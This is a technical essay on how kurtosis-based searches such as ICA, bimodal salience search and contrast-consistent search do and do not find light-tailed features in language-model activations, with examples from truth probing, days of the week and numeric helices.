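A search can miss a feature because its κ has the wrong sign, because it ranks too low, because its κ happens to be zero, or because its values really are Gaussian. Each problem needs a different remedy:

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | A balanced binary feature, when the search maximises κ | Using \|κ\|, or minimising κ |
| Low rank | The same feature in a list sorted by \|κ\| | A longer list, or a measure that limits the effect of rare values |
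| Zero κ | A yes/no feature that is on for 21.1% of tokens | A statistic other than κ |
| Gaussian values | A quantity that follows a Gaussian distribution | Information other than the shape of the projection |

A noise-free yes/no feature has zero excess kurtosis (κ) if it is on for about 21.1% of tokens. Hyvärinen and Oja regard non-Gaussian variables with zero kurtosis as very rare, and a feature is indeed unlikely to have exactly that firing rate, but a rate close to it is not unlikely. For any firing rate between 20% and 22%, κ is between about −0.2 and +0.25 (own arithmetic), so even a little noise would make the feature look Gaussian to a search based on kurtosis.

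Switching to log-cosh helps with some of these cases. A feature that is 0 on two thirds of tokens, and +1 or −1 equally often on the rest, has zero κ, but its mean log-cosh is 0.357 rather than the Gaussian 0.375. But log-cosh misses a yes/no feature that is on for about 22.5% of tokens, because its mean log-cosh matches the Gaussian value (own arithmetic). Any search that relies on the average of one function will miss non-Gaussian variables whose average matches the Gaussian one.

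Changing the function being maximised does not help with Gaussian features, because whitened independent Gaussian features have the same joint distribution after any rotation. ICA can still recover a single Gaussian source, because the other sources fix every direction except the last. With two or more, it can at best identify the subspace they span, and the choice of axes within that subspace is arbitrary.

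### Dependence and superposition

The fourth-power rule assumes that features are independent, which is often false for text. Features can be dependent simply because they apply to the same tokens. Suppose two contrasts, such as singular versus plural and common versus proper, apply only to nouns and are 0 on all other tokens. Assume that each divides the nouns evenly and that the two are independent among nouns. If nouns make up a share q of tokens, each contrast has κ = 1/q − 3. An equal blend of the two has κ = −1 among nouns, and therefore κ = 2/q − 3 over all tokens (own derivation).

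If one token in five is a noun, each contrast has κ = 2 and the blend has κ = 7. Both contrasts are super-Gaussian, but neither is a local maximum, because tilting either towards the other raises κ. The blend also scores higher on log-cosh, differing from the Gaussian by 0.128, against 0.064 for each contrast. A positive κ does not guarantee that a maximiser will find a feature. It misses these contrasts because they are balanced on the tokens where they apply.

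Methods that keep their directions at right angles also have trouble with correlated features. In whitened data, the correlation between two projections equals the cosine of the angle between their directions, so two features with a correlation of 0.5 lie 60 degrees apart. Such a method can match at most one of them exactly.

Superposition also weakens the argument, because when there are more features than dimensions, most features cannot be isolated by a projection. Suppose there are m independent features in d dimensions, and each feature adds its value sᵢ times a vector wᵢ to the whitened activation. The largest share of variance that feature i can have in any projection is the squared length of wᵢ. Because the whitened data have variance 1 in each of d dimensions, these squared lengths sum to d, so their average is d/m (own derivation).

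When there are four times as many features as dimensions, the largest share of a projection's variance that a feature can supply is a quarter on average. At that share, a balanced binary feature adds only −0.125 to the projection's κ, while a feature that is on 1% of the time adds about 5.9 (own arithmetic). Heavy-tailed features elsewhere in the mixture can easily outweigh the −0.125 and make the total positive. Some balanced features may have a larger share than average, because a balanced feature that is as strong as the 1% feature when on contributes about 25 times as much variance to the raw activations.

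Superposition also removes the guarantee that a full ICA basis includes the light-tailed features. When there are more features than directions, heavy-tailed features can fill the whole basis. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the ICA model does not hold, ICA finds the most non-Gaussian projections, which need not be the original sources.

### What ICA finds in language models

Liu and Han's June 2026 study is the largest test of these ideas on language models. Their starting intuition was that many interpretable directions respond selectively to some tokens, which should make projections onto those directions non-Gaussian. They ran FastICA separately on every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations from each model. They also ran it on the embedding layer, which holds one fixed vector per vocabulary token.

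On unscaled activations, with the usual rule that every component must stabilise, FastICA converged on only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han raised this to 10 by scaling the activations to equal length and accepting a layer if 95% of its components had stabilised. For layers that still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

In all three models, random directions had κ close to zero, public SAE directions had higher values, and ICA components had the highest. SAE training does not directly reward kurtosis, so the intermediate values of SAE directions support the link between sparse features and heavy tails. The comparison does not measure how many interpretable light-tailed directions exist, because both ICA and SAEs are likely to favour heavy-tailed ones.

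To see what the components represent, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 converged components from each model. Annotators tried to describe each component, then wrote prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that should not. They found descriptions for 142 of the 150 components and had high confidence in 127 of them. A second expert tested those 127 descriptions with new prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The largest group, 54 components, responded mainly to particular words, but others responded to phrases, topics, positions or repetitions far back in the text.

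The appendix lists κ for all 150 sampled components, and none of the 142 labelled ones has a negative value. The lowest κ among these is 0.4, for a Gemma component that annotators described, with low confidence, as responding to "to" plus a verb. The lowest with a high-confidence description is 1.2, for a Gemma component that responds to phrases placing an event or change at a certain time. The only component with a negative κ (−1.1) comes from layer 2 of GPT-2 and is one of the 8 that the annotators could not interpret.

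The components with low κ were in general much harder to interpret (own count from the appendix):

| κ | Components | High confidence | Medium or low confidence | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 or higher | 140 | 126 | 12 | 2 |

This is the best available evidence that the kurtosis criterion works for ICA components. Some of the low-κ components may be noise, or blends produced by dependence and superposition. But part of the gap may come from how Liu and Han selected examples for annotators. Annotators labelled only the side of each component with the strongest response and started from its highest-scoring examples. They looked at moderate, near-zero and opposite responses only when the pattern was ambiguous. A balanced binary component has no strongest examples, since its response has the same size on every token, and the natural way to interpret it is to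 compare its two sides.

The measure of context has a similar bias. Liu and Han shortened the text before a token to find how many recent tokens the model needed for a component to remain among the 15 strongest. This number correlated with κ at −0.41 to −0.50. They suggest that components with high κ are easier to explain because they respond to local patterns, which are visible in a few top examples.

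However, a component with light tails rarely ranks among the 15 strongest, even if it needs little context. In Liu and Han's published prompt tests for GPT-2, a score of about 1.0 ranked 18th and a score of 1.5 ranked 21st. A balanced binary component always scores +1 or −1, so it would usually fall outside the top 15 and receive the maximum value of 11 tokens. The component with κ = −1.1 did receive this maximum. Some of the correlation may therefore come from the ranking rule rather than from a real difference in how much context components need (own inference).

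One negative value in 150 suggests that clearly sub-Gaussian components are uncommon in these ICA bases. Treating the 150 as a single random sample, the true share could be as high as about 3.7% (own arithmetic, exact 95% interval), or some 28 of the 768 components in a full basis for one layer of GPT-2. The share among features could differ, because ICA returns at most one component per dimension and these models probably represent far more features than that. Excluding components that had not converged may also have affected the count, since the measure of non-Gaussianity is nearly flat around nearly Gaussian directions and FastICA may not converge reliably there.

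### Light-tailed components treated as noise

Even when ICA finds a light-tailed component, the analysis that follows may discard it. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, computed 512 components from vectors that represent single words. For every word, they noted which component had the largest absolute value. In about 361 components, more than 70% of the words assigned to the component lay on one side. In about 161, the words were few and scattered over both sides. (These are averages over several runs and add up to slightly more than 512.)

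Musil and Mareček suggested that the one-sided components are the interpretable ones and that the others mostly contain noise. Their tests support the first claim. People shown four of a component's most extreme words and one unrelated word picked out the unrelated word 42% of the time, compared with 31% for the original coordinates and 20% for guessing. Musil and Mareček expected a score of at most about 50%, because the test covered both ends of every component and usually only one end was interpretable.

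A balanced binary component would nearly always fall into the scattered group. Its values are all +1 or −1, so for almost every word, another of the 512 components has a larger absolute value. The few words assigned to it would lie on both sides, as they would for noise (own inference). The word test would not reliably reveal the feature either, because all the words on one side have the same value and none is extreme.

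In later work on the Llama 3 models, *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024), Musil and Mareček turned ICA components into yes/no features. They divided each word's component values by the length of the word's component vector, and counted a feature as present if the absolute value of the result exceeded a threshold. They assumed only one end of each component has a meaning.

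This procedure suits rare features but erases balanced ones. If a component is always +1 or −1, its absolute value is always 1, so whether it passes the threshold depends only on the length of the word's vector (own derivation). The resulting yes/no feature would separate words with long vectors from words with short ones, rather than +1 words from −1 words.

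## Truth value as a balanced binary feature

In a set where half the statements are true and half are false, truth is a balanced binary feature. A direction that perfectly separated true statements from false ones, with no other variation, would have κ = −2. Truth is a good test case because researchers have tried to find such a direction without labels, and one of their methods amounts to a search for light tails.

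### Contrast pairs

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to answer yes/no questions from a model's activations, without using the correct answers or the model's own output. They turned each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into a contrast pair of texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. They ran both texts through the model and recorded the activation at the last token of each.

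The members of a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and did the same separately for "No". They also put the two sets on a common scale, which gives h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No". Two of their three methods use only the difference, c = h⁺ − h⁻.

Anything that contributes equally to both texts, such as the topic of the question, cancels in c. This can change κ a great deal. Suppose truth adds +1 or −1 to a projection, the topic adds Gaussian variation with variance 3, and each text has independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.5. For single statements, truth accounts for 22% of the variance and κ is about −0.1. In the differences, the topic cancels, so truth accounts for 80% of the variance and κ is −1.28 (own arithmetic).

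The balance comes from the choice of questions. The projection of c lies on one side when the right answer is "Yes" and on the other when it is "No", so the firing rate is the share of questions whose answer is "Yes". Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all ten of their datasets, which makes this share one half. If the answer were "Yes" for four out of five questions, κ would be +0.25 even without noise (own arithmetic).

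### Contrast-consistent search

The best known of the three methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), learns a direction θ and an offset b. It converts each normalised activation h into a probability that the text is true, σ(θᵀh + b), where the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two texts of a pair receive the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for that pair is

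[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. Minimizing this term alone would allow both probabilities to be 0.5 for every pair. The second term adds 0.25 in that case and nothing when one of the probabilities is 0.

Burns and colleagues minimised the average loss from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss. They predicted "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ was above 0.5. Since the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", they tried both assignments on the test set and reported the higher accuracy.

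The loss contains no fourth moment. It is low when the two texts in each pair lie far from a boundary, on opposite sides, which leaves few pairs near the middle. A balanced binary feature fits this description well.

### The top principal component

The second method needs no training. It finds the direction along which the differences c vary most, the top principal component, and splits the questions by whether their projection onto it is above or below zero. This assumes that truth causes most of the variation that remains after the effects of the last word and the topic are removed.

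This method depends on differences in variance, which whitening removes. Burns and colleagues consider relying on variance a weakness, because a network could stretch or shrink a direction without changing its behaviour if later layers compensated. They therefore added a third method that ignores scale.

### Bimodal salience search

Bimodal salience search looks for a direction along which the differences fall into two tight groups. For a direction θ, let y = θᵀc. The loss is

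L = [Var(y given y < 0) + Var(y given y ≥ 0)] / Var(y)

The numerator measures the spread within the two groups, and the denominator measures the total spread. The search starts from a random unit vector and takes 20 gradient steps, rescaling the vector to length 1 after each step. Burns and colleagues ran the search from 20 random starts and kept the direction with the lowest loss.

This is in effect a search for a sub-Gaussian direction. If the distribution of y is symmetric around zero and z is its standardised version, the loss simplifies to

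L = 2 − 2(E|z|)²

(own derivation). Minimising it means maximising the average distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. That average is highest for a balanced binary feature, where every value lies exactly one standard deviation out. Some other cases follow, with Δ again the separation of the two clusters in standard deviations (own arithmetic):

| Projection | κ | Loss L |
|---|---|---|
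| Balanced binary, no noise | −2 | 0 |
| Balanced binary, Δ = 4 | −1.28 | 0.37 |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 0.50 |
| Balanced binary, Δ = 2 | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.73 |
| Laplace | 3 | 1.00 |
| On for 1%, Δ = 10 | 23.5 | 1.25 |
| On for 21.1%, Δ = 10 | 0 | 0.29 |
| On for 1%, no noise | 95 | 0 |

The loss ranks the projections in the first seven rows in the same order as κ. The uniform distribution scores better than the Gaussian even though it has only one group, so the search does not require two peaks, despite its name.

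The last two rows differ because the loss is low for a clean split, even between groups of unequal size. Any noise-free yes/no feature has a loss of zero. With noise, a rare feature has a high loss because the dividing line at zero cuts through the middle of the large "off" group. A feature that is on for 21.1% of cases, which has the same κ as a Gaussian, still has a low loss if its two groups are far apart, but at Δ = 4 the loss rises to about 0.79.

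Outliers also affect the loss L much less than they affect κ. In the earlier example of a balanced projection with one outlier per thousand values, κ rises from −2 to about +0.1, but L rises only from 0 to 0.07 (own arithmetic).

Burns and colleagues report these accuracies, averaged over five models and all ten datasets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% |
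| Top principal component | 70.1% |
| Bimodal salience search | 70.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

Calibration here means shifting the threshold until half of the model's answers fall on each side of it. The averages leave out a sixth model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. On T0, the top component reached only 65.3%, compared with 79.0% for bimodal salience search and 77.6% for CCS.

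The paper reports a standard error of at most about 0.8 points for such an average, so the differences between the three unsupervised methods are too small to rank them. A criterion that rewards light tails therefore did about as well as one based on logical consistency. But the contrast pairs helped it a great deal by removing most of the competing variation beforehand. The result does not show that the same search would find truth in activations from ordinary text. Even within contrast pairs, when there are more dimensions than questions, some directions split the training set cleanly by chance.

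### Other prominent binary properties

These methods refer to truth only in how they build the pairs. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that the methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues first give a short proof about CCS. For any property that divides the questions into two groups, let h be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero, so it is optimal whether or not h has anything to do with truth. They acknowledge that the proof shows only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can express them or that training will reach them, so they also tested what training finds.

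One experiment randomly added the word "Banana" to the prompts for half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. The task was to tell whether each review was positive. Each method was trained from 50 random starts on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. The top component and k-means, a standard clustering method, separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, and many CCS runs did so with 100% accuracy.

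A more natural distraction had a similar effect. The prompt described an expert called Alice and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may track whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than the opinion itself.

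In a topic-classification task, the prompt only implied an opinion: its worked examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS runs then predicted her wrong answers on texts about companies, while the other methods mostly stayed accurate. Another experiment added no distraction and used questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy depended on whether the prompt told the model to interpret the questions literally.

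Farquhar and colleagues did not test bimodal salience search, but their objection should apply fully to it (own inference). A random half-and-half split is a balanced binary feature, with the same κ of −2 and the same loss of 0 as truth. If both are present, the search will select the one whose groups are tighter relative to the distance between them, and the top component will align with the one with the larger variance, whether or not that feature is truth.

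### Cluster normalisation

"Banana" can distract these methods even though the word appears in both texts of a pair and should cancel in the difference. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) attributes this to interactions between features. In a simplified version of the paper's argument, the difference between a "positive" and a "negative" ending is a vector u₁ in the "Banana" texts and a slightly different vector u₂ in the "Shed" texts. Normalisation subtracts the overall average, (u₁ + u₂)/2, which leaves (u₁ − u₂)/2 for the first group and the exact opposite for the second. This remainder is a new balanced binary feature.

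The remedy is to normalise each group separately. Laurito and colleagues average the two activations of each pair, which should cancel truth and the final label but keep the distracting word. They cluster these averages and then normalise the "positive" and "negative" activations within each cluster. This subtracts u₁ from one group and u₂ from the other, which removes the distraction from the differences. They cluster only in training, so the resulting direction has to work on test data normalised in the ordinary way.

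With Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, the accuracies on film reviews were:

| Distraction | Method | Standard | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | Top component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's opinion | Top component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.94 on the texts with random words and 0.85 on those with Alice's opinion. Laurito and colleagues also found the distractions less harmful than Farquhar and colleagues had, and could not reproduce the result about companies on any of three models.

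Cluster normalisation answers part of the objection, because it removes a competing property if that property is visible in the pair averages and the clustering picks it up. However, it made no difference to the sensitivity to instructions. On a set of claims that included many common misconceptions, the top component reached 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with a prompt requesting care, with or without cluster normalisation. The method also does not separate what the model represents as true from what a character in the text would believe, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) cites a related concern from earlier critics, that a probe may track how commonly people hold a belief.

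### How general truth directions are

Researchers can find truth directions more reliably with labels. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple factual statements linearly. Probes (small classifiers trained on activations) might exploit differences in wording between true and false statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the words alone, and on most truth datasets they did little better than chance. In one test of transfer to a different dataset, the word-only classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, while the published probes had reached 0.96 and 0.99.

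*Truth is Universal* (2024) found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional subspace rather than along a single line. One axis distinguishes true from false in both affirmative and negated sentences. The other, called the polarity direction, also distinguishes them, but its sign flips for sentences with "not".

The polarity direction is a second balanced binary feature. It may represent whether the named city is in the named country, regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies it (own inference). "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false, but both fall on the same side of the direction, as do all other statements that pair a city with its actual country. In a dataset with equal numbers of true affirmative, false affirmative, true negated and false negated statements, this property and truth both have κ = −2.

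An unsupervised method can easily pick the wrong one, even when nobody has planted a distraction. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a preprint by an independent researcher, took pairs of true and false statements, half with "not" and half without, and computed the main direction of their differences in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its cosine similarity was 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

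The outcome may depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. The two explained equal shares at layer 12, and the general direction explained more in the middle layers. Truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic statements than for simple facts.

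Recent papers also disagree about how well a single truth direction generalizes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, where probes trained on simple statements generalized to logical combinations and question answering. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes generalized between these kinds but were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user.

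A probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. They then removed its direction from the data, trained again, and obtained five orthogonal directions that each worked across domains. They also found directions specific to a single domain. A search for the lowest κ would therefore probably encounter several truth directions rather than one, along with competing features such as polarity.

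### Two-peaked or graded truth

If models represented truth as a binary feature, projections of true and false statements would form two peaks. Burns and colleagues say that true and false examples are often well clustered. They also show a histogram of CCS probabilities for one dataset, but its shape is weak evidence because the sigmoid and the second term of the loss both push probabilities towards 0 and 1.

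Accuracy gives a rough, indirect check. Two equally common Gaussian clusters show separate peaks only when Δ is above 2. When Δ is 2, a dividing line halfway between them classifies 84% of cases correctly (own arithmetic). The unsupervised methods averaged about 70% accuracy, which corresponds to a Δ of only 1.1, a single broad peak and a κ of about −0.1. But accuracy varied widely, and CCS reached about 94% with one model on Amazon product reviews, which corresponds to two clear peaks and a κ of about −1.0.

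This check assumes that errors come from overlap between the clusters. They could also arise because the model represents some false statements as true, or some true ones as false. The projection might then have two well-separated peaks that do not match the labels, and κ would be lower than the accuracy implies.

Vicidomini's results suggest that the shape of the distribution depends on which facts the model has learned. He measured how well a single direction separates true from false statements using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC was 0.938 for 45 pairs of common facts, just above the 0.92 at which two Gaussian clusters begin to show separate peaks. It was 0.792 for 250 pairs from CounterFact, a collection with many obscure facts. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of those facts.

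Two different distributions could explain that lower score (own arithmetic). One is a pair of overlapping clusters 1.15 standard deviations apart, with κ of about −0.12. The other has projections of +1 or −1 for the 32% of facts that the model has learned and 0 for the rest, which would give an AUC of about 0.77, close to the observed value, and κ of about +0.1 before any noise. So even in a balanced set of statements, truth may not have a clearly negative κ if the model has not learned most of the facts.

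Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, question whether truth and falsehood lie on a single axis. They trained probes in 16 models on statements that were true, false or neither, where the last group was about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one axis, the direction for "true" would be the exact reverse of the direction for "false". The two directions were not fully opposed, and they were least opposed for the probe that carried over best to new topics. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also note that a middling score may mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is weak.

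### Truth in ordinary text

All these results come from collections of short statements, usually measured at the last token. In ordinary text, most tokens do not complete a claim. If truth is +1 or −1 on a fraction q of tokens and 0 elsewhere, then κ = 1/q − 3, which is +17 when q is one in twenty. Adding noise lowers this sharply. If true and false statements are 4 standard deviations of the noise apart, κ is −1.28 on a balanced set of statements but about +0.5 on text where q is one in twenty (own arithmetic). The negative value may therefore come from the curated dataset rather than from the way the model represents truth.

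The claims in ordinary text are not balanced either, because writers mostly assert things they believe. If nine claims in ten were true, κ would be +5.1 even when measured only on tokens that complete a claim. It is also unclear how often a model evaluates whether its input is true. Burns and colleagues say that their method requires the model to actively evaluate the input, and that they do not know precisely when it does.

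The closest evidence, from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, casts doubt on the zeros in this calculation. They applied probes trained only on true and false statements to every token of a sentence. The probes confidently classified even words such as "the", "city" and "of" as true or false, before the sentence contained a claim. They often did the same for statements about invented things. The projection onto a truth direction is evidently not always close to neutral on tokens where there is no claim to judge. Its κ on ordinary text would then depend mostly on the distribution of its values on those tokens, and could have either sign.

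No one appears to have published the excess kurtosis of a truth projection on ordinary text. Measuring it would require only a truth direction from an existing probe and a large sample of text. Calculating κ once over all tokens and once over the tokens that complete a claim would show how much of the negative value remains outside the curated sets.

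## Position, magnitude and other continuous quantities

A language model tracks many quantities, such as the year a song came out, the number of characters in a line, or how far into a document a token lies. Whether a quantity has a light-tailed projection depends on how often each value occurs in text and on how the model arranges the values in activation space.

### Lines, circles and detectors

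The simplest way for a network to represent a continuous quantity is along a straight line. The network adds one fixed direction multiplied by the quantity, so the projection onto that direction has the same excess kurtosis as the quantity.

A network can also place the values around a circle, so that they return to the start after a fixed period. A helix combines a circle with a line. A third option is a curve through several dimensions, with overlapping detectors along it that each respond to one range of values. If a detector is either on or off, its κ depends only on the share of tokens in its range.

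The table gives κ for each arrangement without noise (own arithmetic). The bell-shaped quantity is Gaussian and the heavy-tailed one is exponential.

| Arrangement | Uniform | Bell-shaped | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | −1.2 | 0 | +6 |
| Circle | −1.5 in every direction | −0.7 along one axis, +7.3 along the other | About −1.5 if the values wrap around many times |
| Detector | +5.1 for any tenth of the range | −1.8 in the middle, +42 in the tail | −1.7 for the commonest values, +230 far out |

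Angles on the bell-shaped circle have a standard deviation of half a radian (29 degrees), so most points bunch together on one side. The axis along the bunch therefore has light tails, and the axis at right angles to it has heavy tails. The detectors for the bell-shaped quantity cover values within half a standard deviation of the mean, and values two to three standard deviations above it. Those for the heavy-tailed quantity cover values from zero to the mean, and values five to six times the mean. A search for non-Gaussianity would miss a Gaussian quantity represented along a line, but could find it through its detectors. A search for high kurtosis would find the detectors for the rarest values first.

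Continuous quantities can have high kurtosis. Many magnitudes that texts mention, such as incomes and city populations, have long right tails. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature equal to the value of each integer token. Its distribution is given by how often each integer occurs in text. The sign of κ can depend on the scale the network uses to represent the value. If each integer n from 1 to 1,000 occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/n, the value has κ of about +3.6 over number tokens, but its logarithm has κ of about −1.2 (own arithmetic, illustrative frequencies).

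### Dates and places

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for quantities stored along lines. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the Llama-2 models and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. Other datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, historical figures, news headlines, and 31,321 songs, films and books with their release dates.

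In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's R² (the share of variation it predicts) was 0.91 for world places, 0.89 for release dates and 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes with 256 neurons did little better (0.93 for world places), and did worse on New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least in a form that a linear probe can decode.

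If the probe's errors are independent Gaussian noise, R² equals λ, the quantity's share of the projection's variance (own inference). A uniformly distributed quantity would then give the projection an excess kurtosis κ of about −1.0 at the R² for world places, but only −0.15 at the R² for New York City.

However, an accurate probe does not prove that the model has a latitude direction. Gurnee and Tegmark explain that the model might instead have a separate yes/no feature for each country, and the probe could add these up, weighting each by its country's latitude. Latitude would then exist only in the probe. A kurtosis search would return the country features, since a feature for a country with 1% of the places has κ of about 95 across all the places.

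To test whether the model has a real map of places, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right absolute position. For release dates with a missing decade, the error rose only from 0.105 to 0.122. Gurnee and Tegmark call the results weak evidence for a real map, since yes/no features for regions that don't follow national borders could also explain them.

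*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) applies a more flexible probe to the same data. It fits several smooth functions of the date that can be read linearly from the activations, rather than predicting only the date itself. Applied to layer 16 of the smallest Llama-2 model and 29,503 works from 1950 to 2020, the probe produced a curve through several dimensions. A direction that predicts the date well may therefore capture only one projection of a curve.

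### Days and months

The best-known circular feature represents the days of the week. Engels and colleagues found it with sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2. They grouped latents with similar directions into 1,000 clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and scored the results for two-dimensional shapes that do not break down into simpler features. The clusters for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. In each cluster, the values lay in order around a circle.

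Seven or twelve equally common points, evenly spaced around a circle, have a κ of −1.5 in every direction, the same as a continuous circle (own derivation). For seven points, the seventh moment is the first to differ from the continuous case. Kurtosis therefore doesn't show whether any points lie between those for the days.

The distance r from the centre matters more. Engels and colleagues found that the clusters usually had an extra "intensity" direction that changed the radius, which makes the whole shape closer to a cone. If the angle is uniform and independent of r, then

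κ = 1.5 × E[r⁴]/(E[r²])² − 3

for any direction in the plane of the circle (own derivation). This is −1.5 for a constant radius, but it reaches zero when the standard deviation of r² equals its mean.

Models also use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. Engels and colleagues moved the model's point on the circle to another day and replaced the rest of the activation at that token with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day.

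They also reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the point towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this interpretation in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They reproduced the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the point about as far as clock times did.

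Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size along the main early–late direction, which lies outside the plane, changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the ring at an early layer, the model's later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

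Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that part of the stepped pattern comes from the model's scores for the day names, and that truly continuous quantities may behave differently.

They also measured days in 32,799 web excerpts, each ending in the name of a day. Points for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their centre. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. To remove this shift, they substituted the other six days into each excerpt, averaged the seven activations and subtracted the average, which reduced the typical distance to 0.23 ring radii. If the scatter is Gaussian and the days are equally common, κ is about −0.7 before the subtraction and −1.35 after it (own arithmetic). κ therefore stays negative in ordinary text, at least among tokens that name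 a day.

### Numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters represent the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and of

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes the models' representation of numbers as a generalised helix, a line plus four circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in a Fourier analysis of the activations. The paper uses 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

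For whole numbers, the circle with period 2 has only two points. Its sine is always zero and its cosine is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, so it is a balanced binary feature with κ = −2. Coordinates on the other three circles have κ = −1.5, and the line has κ = −1.2 (own arithmetic, assuming equally common numbers and no noise). All eight coordinates that vary are therefore sub-Gaussian.

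To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran an addition problem with the wrong first number and inserted a fitted activation for the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer. The table gives the highest value over all layers for GPT-J, one of the three models:

| Inserted activation | a + b | a − 23 | a × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
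| The real one | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 |
| Top principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 |

The helix did better than an equal number of principal components on addition and subtraction. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the result. The unshuffled helix did worse than principal components on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the models may also store numbers in other ways.

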